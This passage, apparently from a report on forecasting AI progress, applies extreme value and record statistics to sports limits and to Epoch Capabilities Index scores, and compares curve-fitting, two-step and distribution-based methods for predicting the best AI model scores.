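Earlier estimates were quite different. A Tilburg University press release reported that Einmahl and Magnus had put the men's limit at 9.29 seconds, based on the personal bests of 970 men. The newer study had more than 20 times as many results and used a method that allowed for differences between athletes. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) found much more room for improvement in swimming, with estimated limits at 93–95% of the world-record time in most events.

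The men's marathon record shows how such a limit can fail. According to Tilburg University, Einmahl and Magnus thought men could improve the record, then 2:04:55, by at most 49 seconds, which implies a limit of about 2:04:06. By 2017 the record was 2:02:57, and Gruisen estimated that it could fall by about three more minutes. In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30, as World Athletics' *Ratified* confirms. That is more than four and a half minutes faster than the original limit and probably a little faster than Gruisen's.

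Einmahl and Magnus stated that their limits applied to the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. Running shoes have since changed, and *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) used extreme value theory to study the new shoes' effect on the fastest times. An estimated endpoint describes the distribution that produced the data, so it can't account for an invention that moves the whole distribution.

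Weightlifting raises another difficulty because official results don't show how much each athlete could have lifted. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) analysed 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes between 2017 and 2026. A lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk, and chooses the weight each time. The official result is the heaviest successful attempt. A lifter who succeeds at 185 kg and fails at 190 kg might have managed 188 kg, or might have been lucky at 185 kg.

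Leonelli treated each athlete's capability on the day as unobserved and estimated it from the successes, the failures and the weights the athlete chose. As in the ECI, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. A first attempt at exactly the athlete's capability succeeds half the time, and one 2% below it succeeds about 73% of the time. The estimates for men weighing 110 kg depend heavily on the data and the model:

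| Data and model | Limit for the snatch | Limit for the clean and jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest lift since 2019 (no model) | 200 kg | 242 kg |
| Best lifts, treated as independent | 212 kg | 257 kg |
| Best lifts, with each athlete's results linked | 219 kg | 307 kg |
| All attempts and chosen weights, with results linked | 206 kg | 245 kg |

Linking each athlete's results made the limits less certain, because 30 results from one champion provide less information about the tail than single results from 30 different athletes. With only the best lifts, the probability that a finite limit exists fell to 0.82 for the snatch and 0.79 for the clean and jerk. Adding the failures and the chosen weights raised it above 0.999 for both.

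Even the full model could not reliably estimate from competition results alone how much a lifter's performance varies between attempts. When Leonelli let the model estimate that variation freely, the limit for the men's snatch became infinite. The published estimates therefore fix the variation at a value close to what strength tests have found. For women weighing 86 kg, the limits were 12% and 16% above the heaviest recent lifts, and the probability of a finite limit was lower, at 0.96 for the snatch and 0.94 for the clean and jerk.

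Nobody could estimate a limit for AI in this way from a half-year of ECI scores. Einmahl and He used more than a thousand results, roughly the top 5% of their data, while the top 5% of 41 models is only two models. AI also changes much faster than weightlifting. Leonelli found that the typical capability of male lifters rose by about a third of a kilogram a year, whereas the average ECI score rose by about one spread between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

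### Four half-years of AI models

The normal formula is more useful for checking whether the best score is in line with those of other models released around the same time. The individual scores for this check come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, and the other figures below are calculated from them.

| Period | Models | Mean | Spread | Expected best | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
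| July–December 2024 | 31 | 124.2 | 12.0 | 148.9 | 142.7 |
| January–June 2025 | 33 | 138.8 | 5.1 | 149.5 | 147.5 |
| July–December 2025 | 27 | 145.8 | 4.6 | 155.0 | 155.1 |
| January–June 2026 | 41 | 150.6 | 5.3 | 162.2 | 162.5 |

The formula was 6.2 points too high in the second half of 2024, mostly because four models scored below 110: the three smallest versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect and its partners. Calculating the spread involves squaring each model's distance from the mean, so very low scores have a large effect. These four models account for more than 60% of the variance (the square of the spread), and the smallest, which scored 87.28, accounts for almost a third alone.

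Without the four weak models, the mean would be 127.9, the spread 6.9 and the expected best 141.8, which is within a point of the actual best. Including them lowers the mean by 3.7 points but raises the expected best by 7.1. Releasing weak models should not raise the expected top score, but it does in this formula because a normal distribution is symmetrical, so a long lower tail implies an equally long upper one.

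However, removing models that don't fit after seeing the answer is a poor general rule, because an analyst could adjust the cut-off until the formula worked. It would be safer to fix the rule for including models in advance, or to estimate the spread from the upper half of the scores. For the second half of 2024, the median is 127.5. The distance from the median to the 84th percentile equals the spread in a normal distribution, and using it as the estimate gives an expected best score of about 140 without excluding any models.

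The close fits in the last two periods are partly luck. The best of 27 to 41 normally distributed scores has a standard deviation of about half the spread, according to the formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues. That is roughly 2.5 ECI points in the three later periods, so the 2-point miss in early 2025 is ordinary. Even if scores were exactly normal, the best of 41 would fall within 0.3 points of its expected value only about one time in ten. Chance alone could also have produced the miss in the second half of 2024, when half the spread was about 6 points.

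The calculation is partly circular, since the top model helps determine the mean and spread. Without Claude Fable 5, the 40 models from the first half of 2026 have a mean of 150.3 and a spread of 5.0, which gives an expected best score of 161.3 for a group of 41. The calculation also treats related models as independent.

Some of the spread comes from progress within each period. If the whole distribution rose steadily by 7 points over six months, that rise alone would create a spread of about 2 points. Removing it would reduce the spread in the first half of 2026 from 5.3 to about 4.9. The formula would then need to account separately for the advantage of models released in June over those released in January.

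Despite these weaknesses, the table helps explain why the best score rose. Between the last two periods, the expected best increased by about 7 points. The higher mean contributed 4.8 points, the 14 additional models contributed 0.8 with the spread held at its earlier value, and the wider spread contributed the remaining 1.6.

A forecaster would have needed those three numbers before the models came out. Suppose one had correctly guessed at the end of 2025 that developers would release 41 models in the next six months, but had used the latest mean and spread available then. The formula would have given 155.8, 6.7 points below Claude Fable 5's score in June.

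## Why do new AI records arrive more often than chance alone would produce?

If every new AI model were an independent draw from the same distribution, records would soon become rare. The first model would set a record automatically, the second would have an even chance of beating it, and the hundredth would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all the models before it.

Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the standard argument. Among n i.i.d. scores without ties, each is equally likely to be the highest. The n-th score is a record if it is the highest of the first n, so

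P(the n-th score is a record) = 1/n

The expected number of records among n models is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The shape of the distribution does not affect the number of records, which depends only on how the scores rank. Converting percentages to log-odds preserves the ranking, so it leaves the count unchanged. Krug also shows that records are independent under these assumptions, so a record by the 50th model does not change the probability of one by the 51st. The variance of the count is therefore the sum of 1/k − 1/k² for every k from 1 to n.

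Waiting times follow from the same rule. Suppose t models have already come out. The chance that none of the next k sets a record is

t/(t + 1) × (t + 1)/(t + 2) × … × (t + k − 1)/(t + k) = t/(t + k)

By chance alone, after 100 models there is a 50% chance that none of the next 100 will set a record, and a 10% chance that none of the next 900 will. Very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite. The ratio of each record's position to the previous record's position is a more useful measure. It exceeds r with a probability of about 1/r, so its natural logarithm averages 1. The positions of successive records therefore typically grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and so do the gaps between them.

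*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) uses percentiles to explain why records become harder to beat by chance. Beating a record at the 90th percentile takes 10 attempts on average. The new record will on average be at the 95th percentile, and beating a record there takes 20. The number of attempts doubles in this example, but some new records land much nearer the top than average, and over many records the number typically grows by a factor of e per record.

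In a study mainly about forecasting, Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021, along with 1,731 records for finishing video games quickly. The time between records stayed roughly constant, or at most grew slowly and steadily, unlike what chance alone would produce. Erdil and Sevilla thought the mismatch was too obvious to need a statistical test.

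However, that comparison measured waits in calendar time, so the constant waits could mean that researchers were making more attempts each year. The AI series were also short, with at most 13 improvements on any benchmark. A better test would also count the models that failed to set records.

### Nineteen records instead of six

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 makes that test possible because it includes models that didn't set records. The counts below are new calculations from its scores. For 230 models drawn from a fixed distribution, the expected number of records is 6.0, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The table contains 19 records, and the chance of getting at least that many from a fixed distribution is below 1 in 100,000.

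| Year | Models | Records expected from a fixed distribution | Actual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 62 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 2025 | 60 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 0.3 | 4 |

All of the excess records came after 2023. GPT-4, the fifth model in the table, kept the record for the next 54 releases, which is the sort of wait the theory predicts. Claude 3 Opus broke that record in February 2024, when the table had reached 61 models. The next 16 gaps between records ranged from 3 to 21 releases, averaging about 10 for the first eight and about 8 for the last eight, whereas the theory predicts that waits grow longer. If each record's position in the table had been e times the previous one, 16 more records would have taken more than 500 million models.

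The number of records depends on how we order models released on the same day, because the table gives dates but not times. The count of 19 allows at most one record a day. On 5 March 2026, for instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and both beat the previous record, but only one of them counts. Ordering each day's models from weakest to strongest would count both and raise the total to 27. Ordering them randomly would give about 22.6 on average.

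The rule of one record a day also lowers the expected number of records, from 6.0 to about 4.9. Most of that reduction comes from the first day in the table, when Meta released four LLaMA models of different sizes. Under any of these rules, the actual number is at least three times the expected number.

Measurement error can't explain the excess of records by itself. If random errors always come from the same distribution, they become part of each draw, and the chance that the nth result is a record is still 1/n.

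Fixed distributions also fit records poorly outside AI. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared several models with 171 series of records from sports, games, biology and technology. Independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of the series.

### More attempts

One way to repair the theory is to keep the distribution fixed but let the number of attempts grow. Yang proposed this in 1975 to explain why Olympic records fell so often. As Krug sets out the model, N(1) people compete in the first Games, N(2) in the second, and so on. Everyone who has ever competed is equally likely to hold the record, so the chance of a new record at the n-th Games is

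N(n) / (N(1) + N(2) + … + N(n))

If the number of competitors grows by a factor a from one Games to the next, this chance settles at 1 − 1/a instead of falling towards zero, because the newest group is always a fixed share of everyone who has competed so far. Yang put a at about 1.08 for each four-year period, which gives a chance of about 7%. He concluded that population growth was too slow to explain how often records were actually set.

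For AI, a growing number of releases would not explain the extra records in the count above, because the 200th release has a 1 in 200 chance of setting a record whether it comes out a month or a year after the 100th. The growth would have to be in attempts that the table doesn't show. A developer may try many designs, settings and training runs and release only the best result. If the number of these hidden attempts grew by a factor a from each release to the next, the record rate would again settle at 1 − 1/a.

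From January 2025 to June 2026, after the pace changed when reasoning models arrived, 11 of 101 releases set records. To produce that rate by chance alone, the number of hidden attempts would have to grow by 12% with each release. At about 67 releases a year, that compounds to a more than 2,000-fold annual increase. Developers' training runs are very unlikely to have multiplied that quickly.

Economists use a similar model for technology as a whole. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treated research as sampling from distributions of possible production techniques, with the best technique found so far forming the frontier. He wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, so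 maintaining the same rate of breakthroughs takes more and more researchers.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, points out that productivity grows exponentially in Kortum's model only if the number of draws grows exponentially and the distribution has a heavy, power-law upper tail, as in the Fréchet family. Jones replaces both conditions by assuming that ideas are combinations of ingredients. Each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N possible recipes, or about a thousand for 10 ingredients and about a million for 20. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that the best recipe improves exponentially even when the distribution is normal or exponential.

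A 2,000-fold increase seems less absurd if researchers are combining ingredients, because 11 more ingredients would be enough. But Jones's model assumes that researchers learn how good each recipe is before adding it to their collection, and an AI developer can't train and test every combination of data, design and training method. Erdil and Sevilla also doubted that this assumption describes how people improve records.

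### A moving distribution

The other repair lets the distribution move. Ballerini and Resnick proposed it in 1985 for sports in which the athletes themselves improve. The score of the n-th release is

X(n) = Y(n) + cn

where c is the drift per release and Y(n) is i.i.d. noise, meaning everything that makes one model better or worse than the trend. If c is positive and the noise has a finite average, the record rate settles at a level above zero.

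The exact rate is usually hard to calculate, but it has a simple form when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is

F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/b))

The scale b sets how widely the noise varies. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give the derivation:

1. Suppose the newest model has noise y. A model released i places earlier had ci points less help from the drift, so it scored lower than the newest model only if its own noise was below y + ci.
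2. For Gumbel noise, the probability of that is F(y + ci) = F(y)^(αⁱ), where α = e^(−c/b).
3. The newest model is a record if this holds for all n − 1 earlier models. Multiplying the probabilities gives F(y) raised to the power α + α² + … + α^(n−1).
4. The last step is to average over all possible values of y. F(y) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average of u^s over that range is 1/(s + 1).

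The result is

P(the n-th release is a record) = 1 / (1 + α + α² + … + α^(n−1)) = (1 − e^(−c/b)) / (1 − e^(−nc/b))

With no drift, α is 1 and the formula returns to 1/n. With positive drift, the denominator approaches 1 as n grows, so the long-run record rate is

1 − e^(−c/b)

With drift, older models matter less to whether a new model sets a record. A model released i places earlier counts as only αⁱ of a competitor, so the effective number of competitors levels off as more models are released.

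A straight line fitted to all 101 scores from January 2025 to June 2026 rises by 0.18 points per release, or about 12 points a year. The scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points around this line. A Gumbel distribution with scale b has a standard deviation of πb/√6, so b is about 3.8. The long-run record rate is then 1 − e^(−0.18/3.8), or 4.6%, which gives between four and five records in 101 releases.

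The drift model comes much closer to the observed 11 records than a fixed distribution, which would have produced an average of only 0.6 in the 101 releases after the 112 models of 2023 and 2024. But 11 is still more than twice the number the drift model predicts. Records are independent when the noise is Gumbel, so we can calculate the model's probability of 11 or more directly, and it is below 1%.

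The spread may be part of the problem. When drift is slow, the expected number of records is roughly the total rise in the trend divided by b. To get 11 records from the same rise, the spread would have to be about 2 points instead of 4.9. Small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano widen the spread but have little chance of setting records. Berdahl and colleagues had the same problem with marathons, where most runners aren't trying to win, and studied only the top 100 finishers. The shape of the noise is the other likely problem.

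### Why thin tails give small, frequent records

The Gumbel distribution has an exponential upper tail, so a model occasionally lands far above the trend, and later models then take a long time to catch up. If the tail is thinner, no model gets very far ahead of the trend. A little upward drift then brings new models level with the record, and one of them soon beats it by a small amount.

Frequency and size are tied together. Over a long period, the best score must rise as fast as the trend, so

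average size of a record = drift per release / record rate

The following estimates keep the same drift and spread and change only the shape of the noise.

| Noise around the trend | Long-run record rate | Expected records in 101 releases | Average size of a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 4.6% | 4.6 | 3.9 points |
| Normal | 7.5% | 7.6 | 2.4 points |
| Uniform | 13% | 13 | 1.4 points |
| Actual results | 10.9% | 11 | 1.8 points |

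The actual results fall between the normal and uniform cases. The largest of the 11 improvements, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, was 3.2 points, smaller than the average improvement Gumbel noise would produce. Eleven records are too few to establish the shape of the tail, but the number of records and the size of the improvements both suggest that it is thinner than the Gumbel distribution's.

Franke and colleagues found the same pattern for very slow drift. They calculated how much a small drift c adds to the 1/n chance that the nth draw sets a record. For exponential noise with mean ν, the increase is c/(2ν), regardless of n. For distributions with a finite upper limit, it grows as a power of n, and for normal noise it grows very slowly. For power-law tails it shrinks. If the tail is so heavy that the noise has no finite average, drift eventually stops mattering, because the most extreme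 results pull ahead of the trend faster than the drift can close the gap.

Jones draws a similar contrast for a fixed distribution. With a power-law tail, each new best idea improves productivity by a similar percentage on average, so a constant flow of ideas can sustain exponential growth. With a thin tail, the percentage gains shrink, so the flow of ideas has to keep rising to sustain it. Jones cites growing numbers of patents and academic publications as evidence for thin tails, although these counts only roughly measure how often anyone improves on the best existing technique.

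### Records built on earlier records

All these models treat each attempt as a separate draw. Yin and Wang's *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues that this is the main mistake, since people often improve the current best solution instead of starting afresh. They studied more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine datasets, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. In every dataset, the number of records grew faster than ln n but more slowly than n. Records also came in clusters, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining time until the next one was likely to be.

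In one model, an attempt is either radical or incremental. A radical attempt draws a whole new solution at random. An incremental attempt takes the best existing solution and redraws one component, repeating this until the component improves, and then moves on to the next. Each success moves the search to a fresh component that is easier to improve, so one record tends to lead to several more. The model predicts that the number of records grows roughly in proportion to n/ln n as long as some attempts are incremental, whatever their share.

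The model also implies that access to the best solution is a large advantage. In a series of programming contests, Yin and Wang found about 2.3 times as many records when competitors could see each other's solutions as when they couldn't. In data science contests with hidden solutions, the current record holder's chance of setting another record stayed nearly constant, while everyone else's fell roughly as 1/n. OpenAI set 8 of the 11 AI records between January 2025 and June 2026, which is consistent with this account but equally consistent with OpenAI having had better models than its rivals throughout.

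The clustering is harder to find in Epoch's table. For the 16 gaps since Claude 3 Opus, the standard deviation is about half the mean. The two would be nearly equal if records arrived at random at a constant rate, so these records were more evenly spaced than chance alone would predict. Including the long period when GPT-4 held the record makes the two figures about equal. Counting at most one record a day also hides some very short gaps. The AI tasks in Yin and Wang's data had only about 27 algorithms each, so they too are a limited guide to a long series of general-purpose models.

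### What records can't reveal

Erdil and Sevilla raise a more basic objection to explanations that rely on more attempts. If an analyst can freely choose both the shape of the tail and the rate of attempts, the model can fit any series of records, so no observation could prove it wrong. The timing of records from a fixed distribution depends only on the number of attempts, so the analyst can pick a rate that matches the dates. The size of each improvement depends on the tail, so the analyst can then pick a tail that matches the scores.

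A theorem in Jones shows that after K draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K times a random factor that averages 1. One can therefore choose a tail to fit any rising series of best scores, whatever growth one assumes in the number of attempts, K. For example, a best score that rises linearly over time fits an exponential tail if attempts grow exponentially, a power-law tail if they grow only as a power of time, or a normal tail if the logarithm of their number grows with the square of time.

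Drift and extra attempts can even be the same model mathematically. If a developer makes N attempts with Gumbel noise and releases the best, the distribution of the released score is

F(y)^N = exp(−N e^(−y/b)) = exp(−e^(−(y − b ln N)/b))

This is the original distribution moved up by b ln N, with its shape unchanged. Multiplying the number of hidden attempts by e^(c/b) with each release therefore has exactly the same effect as a drift of c points per release. With the values estimated above, a drift of 12 points a year looks the same as a 24-fold annual increase in hidden attempts, and nobody could distinguish the two from a list of released models, even a complete one.

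If the noise in each attempt is instead normal, releasing the best of a growing number of attempts narrows the spread of released scores, whereas drift leaves it unchanged. The spread of ECI scores showed no sign of narrowing between early 2025 and mid-2026. This is only weak evidence against rapid growth in hidden attempts, because much of the spread comes from developers choosing to release models of different sizes.

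To use the clustering of records to tell drift from a widening distribution, we would first need to know the shape of the noise. Berdahl and colleagues state that drift makes one record more likely to follow another, while a widening distribution makes this less likely. But in simulations by Franke and colleagues, records under drift were independent for Gumbel noise, and for the other distributions they tried, one record tended to make another less likely to follow.

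Results that fall short of a record are more informative than the records themselves. At the New York City Marathon, the course record time fell by 15% in the first five years and by only 5% in the next 40. From the records alone, little seems to have changed in those four decades. Berdahl and colleagues looked at the top 100 finishers each year and found that the field improved rapidly and bunched together in the early 1980s, then spread out again.

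The average score of ordinary AI releases rose by 26 points between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. This rules out the simplest version of the extra-attempts model, in which each release is one draw from a fixed distribution and the average stays the same. Separating drift from hidden attempts would require developers to disclose how many candidate models they trained for each release and how all of them scored, including the ones they abandoned. Those figures would show whether the average candidate improved, meaning the distribution moved, or whether developers trained more candidates of the same average quality.

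Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions, has data of this kind because it records unsuccessful entries as well as winning ones. Yin and Wang analysed almost 5.8 million submissions to 2,067 of its contests. In the examples they plot from Kaggle and their other datasets, typical attempts improved modestly over time, but poor ones were still common in the later stages.

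## How are past best results turned into a forecast?

Developers seldom publish scores for the models they abandon, so forecasters have to use the scores of released models. They can extrapolate the size of successive records, fit a curve to the models that were the best when they were released, or project the distribution of scores across all released models and calculate its expected maximum.

### Predicting the size of the next record

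Successive records for finishing a video game quickly tend to improve by less and less. Erdil and Sevilla found that the improvements shrink roughly as a power of the number of records so far, and they applied the same idea to AI benchmarks. Let R(t) be the error rate of the t-th record on a benchmark. They measured each improvement as a fall in log-odds:

improvement(t) = log-odds of R(t) − log-odds of R(t + 1)

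Their model is then

ln(improvement(t)) = α + β ln t + ε

Here α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is a normally distributed random error. Taking exponentials gives a typical improvement of e^α × t^β.

The average α was −1.545, and β was −0.573. The first improvement on a typical benchmark is therefore about 0.21 in log-odds, the fourth about 0.10 and the tenth about 0.06. If the best score is 80%, an improvement of 0.21 raises it to 83.2%, and one of 0.10 to 81.5%.

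Most benchmarks had too few improvements to fit a separate curve to each. Erdil and Sevilla used a random-effects model, which assumes that the benchmarks' values of α come from one normal distribution and estimates that distribution from all the benchmarks together. A benchmark with two known improvements gets an α close to the average, while one with twelve gets an α that depends mainly on its own history. All benchmarks shared one β, because letting it vary did not improve the fit.

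The model was tested on the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. The last improvement on each was hidden, and the model was fitted to the other 967 improvements and used to predict the hidden ones. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, its error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. Its average absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for the no-change forecast. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the data were not enough to determine which pattern was right.

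This test favours the model, because every hidden result was an improvement, so a forecast of no change was certain to be wrong. The fit could also use results from other benchmarks that came out after the hidden result, which a real forecaster would not have had.

A dated forecast also needs the time until the next record. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla modelled the gap between records as

ln(gap after record t) = ζ + γt + ε

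They drew future gaps from this equation if the estimate of γ was positive, and otherwise from the past gaps, because a negative γ would make records arrive ever faster. They then combined the simulated gaps with simulated improvements to forecast speedrunning records eight weeks ahead. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change. They tested the full method only on games, because they started each forecast from at least the 15th record and no AI benchmark in their data had that many.

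Forecasts for a single benchmark also have very wide ranges. The random error has a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so the top of a 95% range is about 54 times the bottom. If a benchmark is at 80% and the forecast is for a typical first improvement, the next record could be anywhere from 80.5% to 95%. The method is more useful for estimating average progress over many benchmarks, or how often very large jumps occur. In the model, about one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than recent ones.

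The long-run forecast also depends on β. If β were below −1, all future improvements would add up to a finite amount, and scores would approach a limit short of 100%. With β at about −0.57, there is no such limit. Erdil and Sevilla took this as weak evidence that benchmarks in 2021 were still far from their ceilings.

Shrinking improvements may be specific to individual benchmarks rather than true of AI in general. On the ECI, the five records from March to October 2025 raised the best score by an average of 1.5 points each, and the next six raised it by an average of 2.0.

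### From date to general capability to a benchmark score

Another method first forecasts general capability and then converts that forecast into a score on a particular benchmark. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared this two-step method with fitting a curve directly to the benchmark's best scores.

They began by finding the undominated models. When the input is release date, a model is undominated if no earlier model scored higher. When the input is training compute, no model with less compute may have scored higher. The direct approach fits an S-shaped curve to these models:

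score = σ(ax + b)

where x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The two-step approach uses

capability = cx + d, fitted to the undominated models

score = σ(e × capability + f), fitted to all models

Substituting the first line into the second gives σ(ecx + ed + f), which is an S-shaped curve in x like the direct one, so any gain in accuracy must come from better estimates of the curve's position and slope. A benchmark may have only three or four record-setting models but dozens of scores, and the second step can use all the scores. This step assumes that weak and strong models follow the same relationship between capability and score.

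A single forecast of general capability converts to a different timetable for each benchmark. If the best models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, they would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which requires 13 points. The same improvement on WeirdML requires 35 points and would take two and a half years.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of capability. One was the first principal component, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. They left the target benchmark out of this calculation to avoid circularity. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

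For the backtest they used 38 models and the same six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues later used for their compute curves. They sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. Only models on the frontier counted towards the error. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses.

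| Capability measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from the date, then the benchmark score from PC-1. Its error was about a third lower than that of predicting the score directly from the date. These figures are noisy because each test group contained few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only about two months, so the backtest offers little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The comparison also lacks a baseline that assumes no change, which makes it hard to judge how much skill an error of 8.2 points represents.

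Another test measured the error from the second step alone, using models whose capability was already known. The error was 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo, so even a perfect forecast of capability would leave a sizeable error in the predicted benchmark score.

Release date is public, and it stands in for both growth in compute and better training methods, though it does not itself cause progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected models and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. A forecaster who relied on compute would have to leave out many of the most important models.

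For their published forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings instead of PC-1 because nearly all leading models had one. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, giving each simple tools for running commands and editing files. With these tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% for models with simple tools and 87% for the best systems. Much of the gap comes from which of these results is being forecast, and better curve fitting would not remove it.

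Uncertainty was estimated by bootstrapping, or refitting the curves to thousands of random resamples of the data. The best systems were forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, models were forecast to match human experts around December 2026, with a wider range from August 2025 to May 2033.

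### A straight line through the record-setters

If general capability is the target, a forecaster can stop after the first step. Epoch AI fits a straight line by ordinary least squares to the 13 reasoning models that were the best of their kind on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The published trend works out as

ECI = 137.3 + 14.2 × years since 12 September 2024

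The models are typically within about 1.2 points of this line. GPT-5 Pro is the furthest away, 2.2 points below. The line gives 169.9 for 31 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3.

The interval combines uncertainty about the scores with the scatter of models around the line. Epoch calculates it as follows:

1. Generate 500 alternative sets of ECI scores that reflect the uncertainty in the benchmark data.
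2. Fit a line to the record-setters in each set. Set d gives an intercept a_d, a slope b_d and a residual standard deviation s_d, which measures the scatter around that line.
3. Around each line, place a Student t distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, and scale it by s_d.
4. Average the 500 distributions and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

In symbols, the probability that a record-setter at time t scores x or less is

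F(x | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((x − a_d − b_d t) / s_d)

where F_ν is the cumulative distribution function of the Student t distribution, and ν is its degrees of freedom, the number of models minus two for a straight line.

Scatter around the published line alone would give a 90% range about 4 points wide at any date. Epoch's range is about 6 points wide in mid-2025, 8 in June 2026 and 10 at the end of 2026. It widens because the 500 lines have different slopes and spread apart beyond the data.

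The formula leaves out the part of the usual prediction interval that accounts for how a different set of releases could have given the line a different slope. Including it would widen the part due to scatter by about a quarter at the end of 2026. The interval also assumes that the straight line continues.

The forecast of 169.9 is for a new record, but the best score to date will usually have been set some time earlier. On an average day between September 2024 and June 2026, the latest record was 32 days old, which corresponds to about 1.3 points of progress. A forecast of the best score to date should therefore be about 168.6.

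The case for using separate lines for reasoning and other models comes from a backtest in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The backtest compared eight curves, including a single straight line, two separate lines, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to early data, predicted later results, then added one observation and repeated. The main measure was the prediction error over the next six months.

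The test covered four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the time horizon from the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch built the other two, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, where a single line did best. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test does not establish that progress is linear.

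Epoch repeated the analysis with different ways of choosing the data. It used record-setters, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score on each day, and daily values that rise smoothly from one record to the next. The smoothed values prevent a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in each case.

Still, Epoch chose the dividing point after seeing the results. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had only the earlier record-setters. A line through the five from March 2023 to June 2024 rises by 2.3 points a year and gives a score of 132 for 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 Pro came out. That model scored 155.1.

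Using a different set of scores, Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the best scores of the following year. Every model that set a new record in their data after that date was a reasoning model. Their line through all the record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. When they allowed the trend to break, the fit placed the break in April 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and the slope roughly doubled from 8 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also placed the break in April 2024.

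Even within the reasoning era, the forecast depends on the starting point. A line through only the last seven record-setters rises by 18 points a year and gives 173.5 for the end of 2026. That is inside Epoch's interval but 3.6 points above its central forecast.

Changing the test can also alter the trend. Costa compared seven models that METR had scored on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time horizon test. If one model's time horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6. A forecaster who joined the two sets of scores without adjustment could mistake the effect of the new test for faster progress.

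### Projecting the mean, the spread and the number of models

The last method forecasts the distribution of all new models and uses the formula for the expected maximum of a normal sample:

forecast best = projected mean + projected spread × c(projected number of models)

The inputs are the half-year figures for the ECI. The simplest rule is to assume that the mean will rise by as much as it did last time and that the spread and number of models will stay the same. No published study seems to have tested this rule, so the forecasts below are new calculations from Epoch's scores, using unrounded values.

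| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in the previous half-year | 138.8 | 145.8 | 150.6 |
| Latest rise in the mean | 14.6 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Projected mean | 153.3 | 152.9 | 155.4 |
| Projected spread | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Projected number of models | 33 | 27 | 41 |
| Forecast best score | 164.0 | 162.1 | 167.0 |
| Actual best score | 155.1 | 162.5 | |

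The forecast for the second half of 2025 was 8.9 points too high. The projected mean was 7.5 points too high, and the projected spread and number of models accounted for the rest of the error. The forecast was based on more models than the actual 27, but correcting the count would have lowered it only to 163.6.

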